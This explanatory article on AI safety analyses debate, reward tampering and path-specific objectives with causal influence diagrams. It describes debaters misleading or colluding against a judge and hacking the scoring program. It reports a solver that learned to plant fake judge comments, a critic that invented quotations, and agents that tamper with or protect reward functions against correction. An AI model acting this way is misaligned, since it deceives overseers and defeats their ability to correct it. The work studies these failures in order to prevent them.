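An overseer who judges an agent's proposals may miss a flaw. Iterated amplification gives her copies of the system to consult, while debate gives her a second system that earns reward by pointing the flaw out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the following game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
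2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system won.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. The systems need to debate only during training, and afterwards a user can ask one of them for its answer.

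A short debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through alone. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. The first system gives a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The second system picks out a wrong half, the first splits that half again, and they repeat this until one number is left. For the numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 halvings, and the judge only has to check whether the last number is prime.

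Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both systems play perfectly. PSPACE is a very large class of problems that includes finding perfect play in any board game of limited length. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with a reliable algorithm. For real debates, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

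### The debate diagram

Everitt and colleagues included debate in their 2019 comparison because some advice takes too long to test. For example, developers don't want to wait 100 years to find out whether the climate plan of a system they are training worked. In their multi-agent diagram, Q is the user's question, and A¹ and A² are the statements made by systems 1 and 2, numbered by turn. The user's judgement J determines the utility nodes R¹ and R², one for each system.

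The 2019 paper does not state which incentives this diagram allows. To apply the single-decision criterion, an analyst can hold system 2's policy fixed and treat system 1's whole policy, Π¹, as its only decision. Two kinds of path then lead to system 1's reward:

$$\Pi^1 \to A^1 \to J \to R^1 \qquad\qquad \Pi^1 \to A^1 \to A^2 \to J \to R^1$$

The graph therefore allows system 1 to have an instrumental control incentive on the judgement, and the same reasoning applies to system 2. It also allows each system to have an incentive to influence what its opponent says, because an opponent with a fixed policy can still respond to earlier statements. For example, a system might ask a question that leads its opponent to exaggerate.

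The diagram can also include a node Y for what happens after the user follows the winning advice. An arrow runs from J to Y, but none runs from Y to either reward, so the graph rules out an incentive to influence the outcome. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts can gain by making them come true, but a debater can't, because its reward arrives before anyone knows the outcome. For the same reason, a debater gains only by convincing the judge and gets no extra reward if its advice works.

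### Honest and misleading equilibria

Suppose a town asks two systems whether a bridge is safe. The inspection records show that it isn't. Each system can describe the records honestly or quote them selectively to make the bridge look safe. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. If both systems take the same approach, each wins half the time. A misleading system beats an honest one with probability q. The table shows one system's expected reward.

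| | Opponent is honest | Opponent misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.3:** be honest | **0.5** | **0.7** |
| **q = 0.3:** mislead | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **q = 0.7:** be honest | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **q = 0.7:** mislead | **0.7** | **0.5** |

When q is 0.3, a system earns 0.2 more by being honest, whatever its opponent does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both systems to be honest. When q is 0.7, a system earns 0.2 more by misleading the judge, and the only equilibrium is for both to mislead her.

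The two games have the same graph, and the incentive on the judgement is the same size in both. In either equilibrium, a system's expected payoff is 0.5, and replacing the judgement with the one its other approach would have produced lowers this to 0.3.

Counterfactual oracles and current-reward-function optimisation work by removing an arrow from the influence diagram. Debate keeps the path through the judge, so its safety depends on the payoffs along that path. In this example, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie means q is below 0.5.

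### The judge as a chance node or as an agent

The 2019 diagram treats the judge as a chance node, which responds to each debate in a fixed way. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also recommend treating the judge as part of the rules of the game, not as a player. If the judge asks questions during the debate, they suggest adding a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts this passive judge with its own model, in which the human is a strategic player.

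A chance node describes an AI judge well if the judge's parameters stay frozen during training. A human judge, however, may put in less effort when checking seems pointless. To show this, the diagram needs a decision node for the judge, with information links from the debaters' statements, and a utility node that depends on her effort and on whether she chose an honest system. The debaters' honesty is a latent variable because she doesn't observe it directly.

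Suppose the town's judge can skim the inspection records or check them thoroughly. A misleading system beats an honest one with probability 0.7 if she skims and 0.3 if she checks. She gains 1 unit of utility if the honest system wins and loses 0.1 if she checks.

If both systems were always honest, checking would be wasted effort, so she would skim. Each system would then gain by misleading her. This game therefore has no equilibrium in which both systems are always honest. It does have these two:

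- Both systems always mislead her and she always skims, because checking can't help when neither system is honest.
- Each system misleads her about 15% of the time, and she checks half of the debates.

The judge can make honesty the systems' best policy by committing in advance to check more than half of the debates. If the diagram instead showed her as a chance node that always checks, q would be 0.3 and the systems would appear honest without that commitment.

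As of late 2026, no published paper seems to give a full causal-game analysis of debate that works out the incentives of both systems and the judge together.

### Collusion and messages outside the debate

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the systems can't both gain by fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues argue that this also holds over many debates. A system may use what it learned in earlier debates, but its best strategy is still to treat each one separately. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might nevertheless cooperate to deceive the judge.

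This can happen if both systems share a goal in addition to winning. Suppose both systems in the bridge example have acquired a preference for keeping the bridge open, worth 0.4 to each of them. The diagram then has arrows from the judgement J to the town's decision Y, and from Y to both utilities. Suppose also that the judge favours honesty, with q = 0.3. If both systems mislead her, the bridge stays open and each system's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If one system switches to honesty, its expected utility falls to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual honesty is still an equilibrium, but it gives each system only 0.5.

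Developers often train a single model to play both sides of a debate. This makes shared goals more likely, because any goal the model learns in training would affect both sides. A diagram could show this as one policy node with arrows to both systems' statements.

The systems could also attack the program that records the result. Irving and colleagues consider a system that hacks the debate so that both sides win forever. In the diagram, a path would run from that system's statements through the scoring program to both rewards, bypassing the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt. However, the opponent would also benefit from the hack, so it might stay quiet.

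A debate can also influence the judge in ways that are unrelated to the verdict. For example, the town's judge might correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe but come away with an unfairly low opinion of its engineer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a debate in which one system reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. Small errors don't change who wins, so a system can slightly bias many of its reports. Each biased report can reveal a little about some hidden fact, and the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

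Holland and colleagues write a system's objective as

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is the additional effect of its messages and λ is how much it values that effect. A diagram could show the additional effect as a node for the judge's other beliefs, with an arrow from the system's statements. If λ is zero, no arrow leads from that node to the system's utility, and any influence on those beliefs is a side effect. If λ is positive, the arrow exists and the graph allows an incentive. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist over several rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only the strategy they studied.

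### Why a true answer can lose

Kovařík and Carey show that truth can lose even when the debaters never lie and the judge reasons correctly. In their model, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and the judge has time for only a limited number of arguments. Three kinds of question cause trouble:

- **One side needs more arguments.** Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 40 of its bolts are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt an even chance. If the honest system has time to show her 30 sound bolts, she still gives the bridge only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. The opponent wins by talking about something else.
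- **The answer depends on every detail.** Each new fact can reverse the conclusion, so the judge may never settle on one.
- **Misleading evidence takes time to explain.** A dishonest system can raise one apparent problem after another until the debate ends.

They also suggest that a debate is probably not a good guide to the truth if a system does much better when it speaks last.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can break a false claim into many difficult subclaims, and its opponent will know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes how Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in human debates about counterintuitive physics questions.

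*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces forms of debate that an honest system can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to avoid writing everything out. Their debate has two different roles:

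1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

If neither system can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that the prover itself can't find it. The estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover that uses a similar amount of computation.

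An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that a bridge is safe because all 40 of its bolts are sound may fail this test. If the bolts are independent and each is sound with probability 0.99, the bridge is safe with probability 0.67, but at 0.95 per bolt this falls to 0.13. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

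*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that its protocol is "instance optimal" unless researchers make further assumptions about the human judgements that settle debates. Improving on it may therefore depend on learning more about how people judge.

### How often judges choose the truth

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six that the debaters chose. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, which made honesty easier to defend than it would be in ordinary language.

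Later researchers tested debate using questions about long stories. In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that longer debates about a story hidden from the judge worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had smaller and less consistent benefits when an AI judge could see the same material as the debaters. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages that the judge could not see.

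In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to the case where the judge can see everything. One system solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first system argued for its solution and there was no critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

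| Debater | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

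*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges in five experiments with 507 participants. The debates covered 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a false one, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recorded which statement the judges believed before and after the debate.

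| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people with weighted votes, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance, but other AI judges also showed no consistent benefit. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

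The false side won about 42% of the debates before individual human judges, so q was roughly 0.42. That favours honesty, but with only about 100 people per experiment, the true figure could be 0.5. The debaters also had not been trained to win these debates, and training could raise or lower q.

### Training systems through debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a benefit from training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate also stops a model from learning to exploit its judge. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic arguing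 that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained much better at recognising wrong solutions, and the solver's accuracy held up. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

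The path from the solver's statements through the judgement to its reward exists in both versions. The critic changed which ways of influencing the judge earned reward, as in the bridge example with a different q, but this didn't happen automatically. In early runs with no word limit on the critic, it won almost every debate by writing long objections that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

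Instructions had much less effect than rewards. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics learned the same fault-finding as critics told to argue against the solution. Kenton and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were correct, so the results may not apply to questions whose answers nobody can check.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained systems on prover-estimator debate and got a much worse result. Their systems either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed nothing useful. They conclude that ordinary training may not find the honest equilibrium even when it exists in theory. But the experiment is weak evidence about more capable systems, because both systems started from a model with only one billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before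 training.

### Collections of AI services

Debate involves two systems with opposed rewards. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that the main danger from AI may come from large collections of services, each with limited resources and a short-term goal. One service might model the world, another make plans and a third choose between them. Everitt and colleagues draw each service as a separate agent with its own decision and utility, and connect the output of one to the input of another. They acknowledge that the collection as a whole doesn't fit naturally into a diagram built around agents.

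For example, a news site might have one service that predicts clicks, another that writes headlines to get high predicted clicks, and a third that retrains the predictor every night. If the headline writer's reward depends only on today's predictions, its diagram has no path from its headlines through readers' tastes to its reward. But today's headlines affect what readers click on tomorrow, and those clicks become training data. Over several months, the services could make readers more interested in outrage, although none of them has an incentive to do so.

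Selection can bring the incentive back, as it can with trained versions of an amplification system. This can happen, for example, if the site's owner keeps whichever combination of services is most profitable. To show this, the diagram needs a decision node for the choice of combination, with a path from that node through readers' tastes to the site's revenue.

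## The schemes side by side

The table below compares the schemes from the previous sections. An asterisk marks an entry that comes from applying the path criterion to the scheme, not from its authors' stated conclusions.

| Scheme | What earns reward | Sensitive variable on a path to reward | What removes the path | Assumption this needs | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | High scores from the reward function in force at each step | The reward function | Nothing | – | Changing the reward function |
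| Current-reward-function optimisation, TI-considering | Future states that the present reward function scores highly | Later reward functions, through the agent's later actions | Nothing removes this path, though later functions no longer set the score | The reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about the world | Preserving the reward function |
| Current-reward-function optimisation, TI-ignoring | The same | None among later reward functions | The agent plans as if its reward function will never change | The reward function is private and state-based | Tampering with sensors |
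| Reward modelling | High scores from a model trained on feedback | Human feedback | Collecting all the feedback before the agent acts | The finished model has few mistakes to exploit | Exploiting those mistakes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | What the human really wants | The human's behaviour | Reward depends on preferences the agent cannot change | The agent has a correct model of how preferences affect behaviour | Getting more information; steering what the human does* |
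| Counterfactual reward function | High scores from the function a safe policy would have led to | The actual reward function, but only as information | Scoring with the counterfactual function | The agent can predict that function | Learning more about that function |
| Supervised learning | Matching a label | None | Labels do not depend on answers | This holds throughout training | None over the label |
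| Oracle | Accurate forecasts | The event it forecasts | Rewarding only unread answers | Unread answers stay secret and the scoring machine is secure | Influencing the scoring machine, if it can* |
| Approval-directed agent | An overseer's approval | The overseer's judgement* | Predicting approval from earlier ratings | The ratings come before the action | Exploiting the overseer's known mistakes* |
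| Iterated amplification by imitation | Matching an answer the user assembled with an earlier system's help | None within one round* | The user settles on the target without seeing the new answer | Nobody selects among trained systems by their final error | Making later targets easier, if selection rewards it* |
| Debate | The judge's verdict | The verdict* | Nothing | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Persuading the judge* |
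| AI services | Each service's own short-term goal | None beyond that goal* | Separate, short-term rewards | Nobody selects combinations by long-term results | Whatever the selection rewards* |

The schemes do different jobs, so the table does not rank them. Supervised learning does well in the table, but it needs someone to supply the right answers. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare five kinds of agent on a single task in a small gridworld. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do, without training any.

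### Rocks and diamonds

The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. Its reward at each step depends on what is in the goal area:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each Θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. If the agent steps on that tile, the sign flips. The user also has a tile, and stepping on it sets both numbers to what the user wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

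The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user expects it to end up correct unless the agent walks around the user or steps on either number's tile. Either action counts as tampering.

The next table shows the rewards per step once the agent has finished pushing, in a setup with two rocks, one diamond and room for all three in the goal area.

| Agent | What it does | Reward the agent counts | Reward the user intended |
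|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the number tiles, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user first, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

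By the user's standard, the TI-considering agent does worst, although it never touches its reward function. It protects a mistake.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly by luck, because it sets off to fetch rocks and the direct route crosses the user's tile. It then reads the corrected reward function and heads for the diamond instead. Like the cleaning robot in the earlier example, it would not have gone looking for the user.

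A direct learner visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's information is trustworthy, and it would ignore a source it had reason to distrust. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer could easily build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake, by having the agent form its best guess about the user's wishes from the data so far and then score every simulated future with that guess. Such an agent sees no benefit in a detour to the user. A direct learner has to include what it would learn along the way in each simulated future.

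### The counterfactual reward function

The last agent in the table uses a reward function that may never be in force. The method works as follows:

1. The designers choose a safe policy, a fixed rule that nobody has optimised for reward. In the gridworld, the rule is to walk to the user and stay there.
2. The agent explores and learns how the user changes the reward function.
3. It predicts which reward function would be in force at each step if it had followed the safe policy from the beginning.
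4. It uses that function to score the states that its real actions will produce.

It therefore maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\,\tilde{\Theta}_t)$$

where S_t is the actual state and Θ̃_t is the counterfactual reward function. Flipping the numbers on the grid changes the actual function but not Θ̃_t, so it earns nothing. Under the three assumptions about private, uninformative and state-based reward functions, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent has only one possible reason to influence the actual function, which is to learn more about the counterfactual one.

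The outcome depends heavily on the safe policy. If that policy were to stand still, the agent would never reach the user in the counterfactual world. Nobody would correct the reward function there, so the agent would collect rocks.

### Three ways to cut a path

The remedies in these examples take a sensitive variable off the path to reward in one of three ways:

- **Score the future with the present copy.** Current-reward-function optimisation does this with the reward function. Belief-based rewards do it with the model the agent uses to interpret its observations.
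- **Use a latent variable that the agent cannot reach.** A direct learner maximises the user's real preferences, which the diagram treats as settled before the agent acts.
- **Use a counterfactual copy.** A counterfactual oracle has to match a world where nobody reads its answer, and the gridworld agent uses the reward function from a world where it behaved safely.

Everitt and colleagues group latent variables and counterfactual copies together, since the agent observes neither. Debate uses none of these methods, because it keeps the path through the judge.

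*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what latent variables and counterfactual copies should achieve. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function the process arrives at depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A weaker property is being unriggable, which means that the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it *expects* to end up with.

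Their chess example shows that the weaker property is not enough. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its point when its own side fails to win. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

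If the learning process is riggable, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss according to every reward function it is considering, to push the learning towards one of them.

### What each method costs

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function may undo its own work when that function changes. Planning for such changes takes more computation. The TI-considering algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state under every reward function that might be in force, while the TI-ignoring algorithm plans with only one. The gridworld has four possible reward functions, one for each combination of signs.

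The drawback of that simplicity is that the TI-ignoring agent does not prepare for corrections. While it still believes diamonds are worth −1, it might push the diamond into a corner, where nobody can get behind the diamond to push it out. A direct learner that is unsure what the user wants has a reason to keep the diamond where it can still be moved.

The main difficulty for a direct learner is the model of the user, which the designer has to supply and the agent cannot check. The counterfactual method avoids this problem if the agent can learn by observing how the user changes the reward function, and if the user would react the same way in the counterfactual world. Both methods can require a lot of computation.

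Both schemes can also lead an agent to ignore a correction. A direct learner ignores corrections it considers uninformative, which is a mistake if its model of the user is wrong. The counterfactual agent ignores corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the user sees the agent scratching the floor with the diamond and changes the reward function to make it stop. Under the safe policy, the agent would have been standing beside the user instead of scratching the floor, and the user would not have made this change, so the agent keeps scratching.

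### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn these remedies into a general method. They divide the state of the world into a part that needs protection (Z) and everything else. The agent gets credit for the effects of its actions on reward, except those that pass through Z.

To calculate this, the designers choose a default action, ā, and estimate how Z would develop after it. They then score every possible action a as if Z had developed in that way:

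$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

The term inside the brackets is the total utility if the agent takes action a but Z has the value it would have had after ā. No path now leads from the action through Z to the objective, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path beside a river would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself. An ordinary agent does this, then takes the short path and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person stayed put. Scored this way, the short path is still blocked and earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person, so the agent takes the long path.

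This agent still responds to what happens, so it takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

The designers can estimate the natural course of Z in three ways, and several earlier remedies correspond to one of them:

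- They can keep Z at its present value. Current-reward-function optimisation does this, as does the frozen model of user preferences that Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommender systems.
- They can use a simple rule for how Z usually changes.
- They can simulate what a default policy would have led to. The counterfactual reward function works this way. So does the decoupled approval method of Uesato and colleagues, where the default is a separate draw from the agent's own policy.

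Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between copies of an environment is a weaker version of the simulated default. Learners return to the same copies after a few steps, so some of the incentive remains.

### What the protected variable has to be like

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be inappropriate for designers to rank them. The reward function itself is another, because once the agent has replaced it, the old one can no longer penalize the change.

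The method is safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They point out that several earlier remedies depended on the same assumption without acknowledging it.

Their own experiment shows what happens when it fails. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender system, in which users become more interested in whatever they see, and protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender strengthens users' existing interests by repeatedly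 showing them the same topics, whether or not it has an incentive to change those interests.

Stability is hard to prove in advance, and a protected variable that is correlated with utility may change systematically even if the agent has no incentive to change it. The objective is also hard to estimate because, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine path-specific effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

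Cutting a path removes helpful influence along with the harmful kind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this with two small games. In the first, a defender is strong nine times out of ten, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak one. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength (holding its ground if strong, retreating if weak). If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, an honest defender averages 2.8 points, while one that bluffs by always holding its ground averages 2.9. When the path through the opponent's decision is cut, only the point for suitable behaviour counts, and the defender learns to be honest.

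In the second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on it. The first player can earn utility only through the bet, so once the path through the bet is removed, every signal is equally good and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful signals in both games by checking each candidate policy for deception and rejecting the deceptive ones. Their check goes through every possible situation, which may be impractical outside small games, and the method needs a safe policy to start from.

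When the protected variable is a person's preferences, choosing a default also becomes a moral question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. One resembles a path-specific objective and scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. It is meant to avoid locking people into their initial preferences, but it does not reward the system for helping them develop better ones, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

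A stricter objective lets the system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Bob hates conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist, so the system has to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The states, actions and rewards are the same as in Bob's case, so any objective that uses only this information will either leave Diana on the couch or turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

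## How the choice of variables and arrows changes the verdict

The path criterion gives a definite answer for any diagram, but two analysts can draw the same system with different variables and arrows and reach different conclusions about its incentives. Earlier sections depended on such choices, including the decisions to leave three arrows out of the diagrams of current-reward-function optimisation and to draw a debate's judge as a chance node.

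### Combining variables

Everitt and colleagues note in their 2019 comparison that analysts can usually split a variable into parts or combine several into one. The state in a Markov decision process can include everything in the agent's environment, even the computer that stores the reward function. Drawing the reward parameter as a separate node splits that state in two.

Suppose a cleaning robot can either clean the floor or try to edit the file that contains its reward function. The original function gives 1 point for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. The edited version would give 10 points for any floor. The file is editable in one building and write-protected in another.

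| | Robot can edit the file | File is write-protected |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | Edit | Clean |
| Incentive on the whole state | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive on the floor | No | Yes |
| Incentive on the reward function | Yes | No |

With a single state node, both buildings have the same diagram, A1 → S2 → R2, and the same verdict. The verdict is correct, because both robots benefit from changing the state, but it doesn't distinguish cleaning from tampering. With separate nodes, the path through the reward function appears only in the building where the robot can edit the file. The theorem in *MONA* has the same limitation. It implies that the agent has a control incentive on the next state, which could include both the task and the program that scores it.

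Combining variables can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the robot can switch the hall light on and off, and its reward depends only on dust in a locked cellar. Neither the light nor the dust is on a path from the robot's action to its reward. If an analyst combines them into one variable, "the state of the house", that variable is on such a path. Combining variables never removes a path if the analyst keeps all the arrows, so a diagram with broad variables and no path is reassuring.

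### Combining values

Combining the *values* of a variable is riskier, because it can make a path disappear. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes insurance companies that offer several plans, and a data scientist who records two of the plans as "cheap". One company is much more likely than the other to recommend a particular one of the two cheap plans. Knowing the company therefore helps predict whether a claim will succeed, even when the plan is known to be cheap. The diagram may then need an arrow from the company to the claim, which it didn't need when the plans were recorded separately.

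The same thing can happen to an incentive. Suppose a sports site can turn casual readers into devoted fans of football or tennis. Football fans click on 10 posts a week and tennis fans on 5. If the diagram records which sport a reader follows, the site has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's interests, because replacing a football fan's interests with those of a tennis fan would lose it 5 clicks a week.

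If the diagram records only whether the reader is a devoted fan, both of the site's choices give that variable the same value, so no arrow runs from the choice to the reader's interests. The difference of 5 clicks appears as a direct effect of the posts. The site still gains by creating football fans, but by the path criterion it no longer has an incentive to influence interests.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a similar effect in image classifiers. A person's youth can affect a classifier's prediction directly or through visible features such as grey hair and glasses. How much of the effect counts as direct depends on which features the analyst includes, but the total effect stays the same. An instrumental control incentive concerns the effect that passes through one variable, so it depends on how the analyst defines that variable.

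### Leaving variables out

An analyst who leaves out a variable normally draws arrows from its parents to its children instead. Everitt and colleagues did this with the reward model in their diagram of reward modelling. For a chance node that the agent doesn't observe, this works if the node has only one child or if its parents completely determine its value.

The node for human preferences, Θᴴ, fails both conditions because it has no parents and affects every piece of feedback. Suppose an owner is equally likely to like or dislike candles, and each of her two ratings reflects her real taste 90% of the time. If her first rating is favourable, her second will be favourable with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In a diagram without the preference node, the ratings would be independent and this probability would be 0.5.

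Adding an arrow from the first rating to the second would restore the right probability but make the diagram wrong about the effect of tampering. It would imply that a robot could raise the chance of a favourable second rating to 0.82 by forging a favourable first one. The chance would actually stay at 0.5, because forging a rating doesn't change the owner's taste.

The reward model would also be harder to leave out of the diagram if its training involved chance, such as random starting weights, and the same model then scored several states. The scores would share errors that the feedback alone could not explain.

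### Equal probabilities, different incentives

A wrong arrow can change the verdict even when every probability is right. Everitt and colleagues show this with two abstract diagrams that differ by one arrow. Suppose a robot at a hotel desk can press a button (D), which always rings a bell (X). The robot's score (U) counts either rings or presses, but an observer cannot tell which.

| | Score counts rings: U = X | Score counts presses: U = D |
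|---|---|---|
| Robot presses, bell rings | 1 | 1 |
| Robot doesn't press, bell is silent | 0 | 0 |
| Robot presses, but somebody silences the bell | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary observations include only the first two rows, where the two systems are identical, so D, X and U have the same joint probabilities in both under any policy. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the third row, which keeps the robot's decision to press but gives the bell the value it would have had if the robot had not pressed. The score falls from 1 to 0 if it counts rings and stays at 1 if it counts presses, so only the robot scored on rings has an incentive to make the bell ring.

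Either diagram for the first robot would satisfy some older definitions of causality for influence diagrams. These definitions require every variable that responds to the decision to come after it in the diagram, but they don't require an arrow from the bell to the score. An analyst who borrows a diagram that satisfies only these definitions could therefore miss an incentive.

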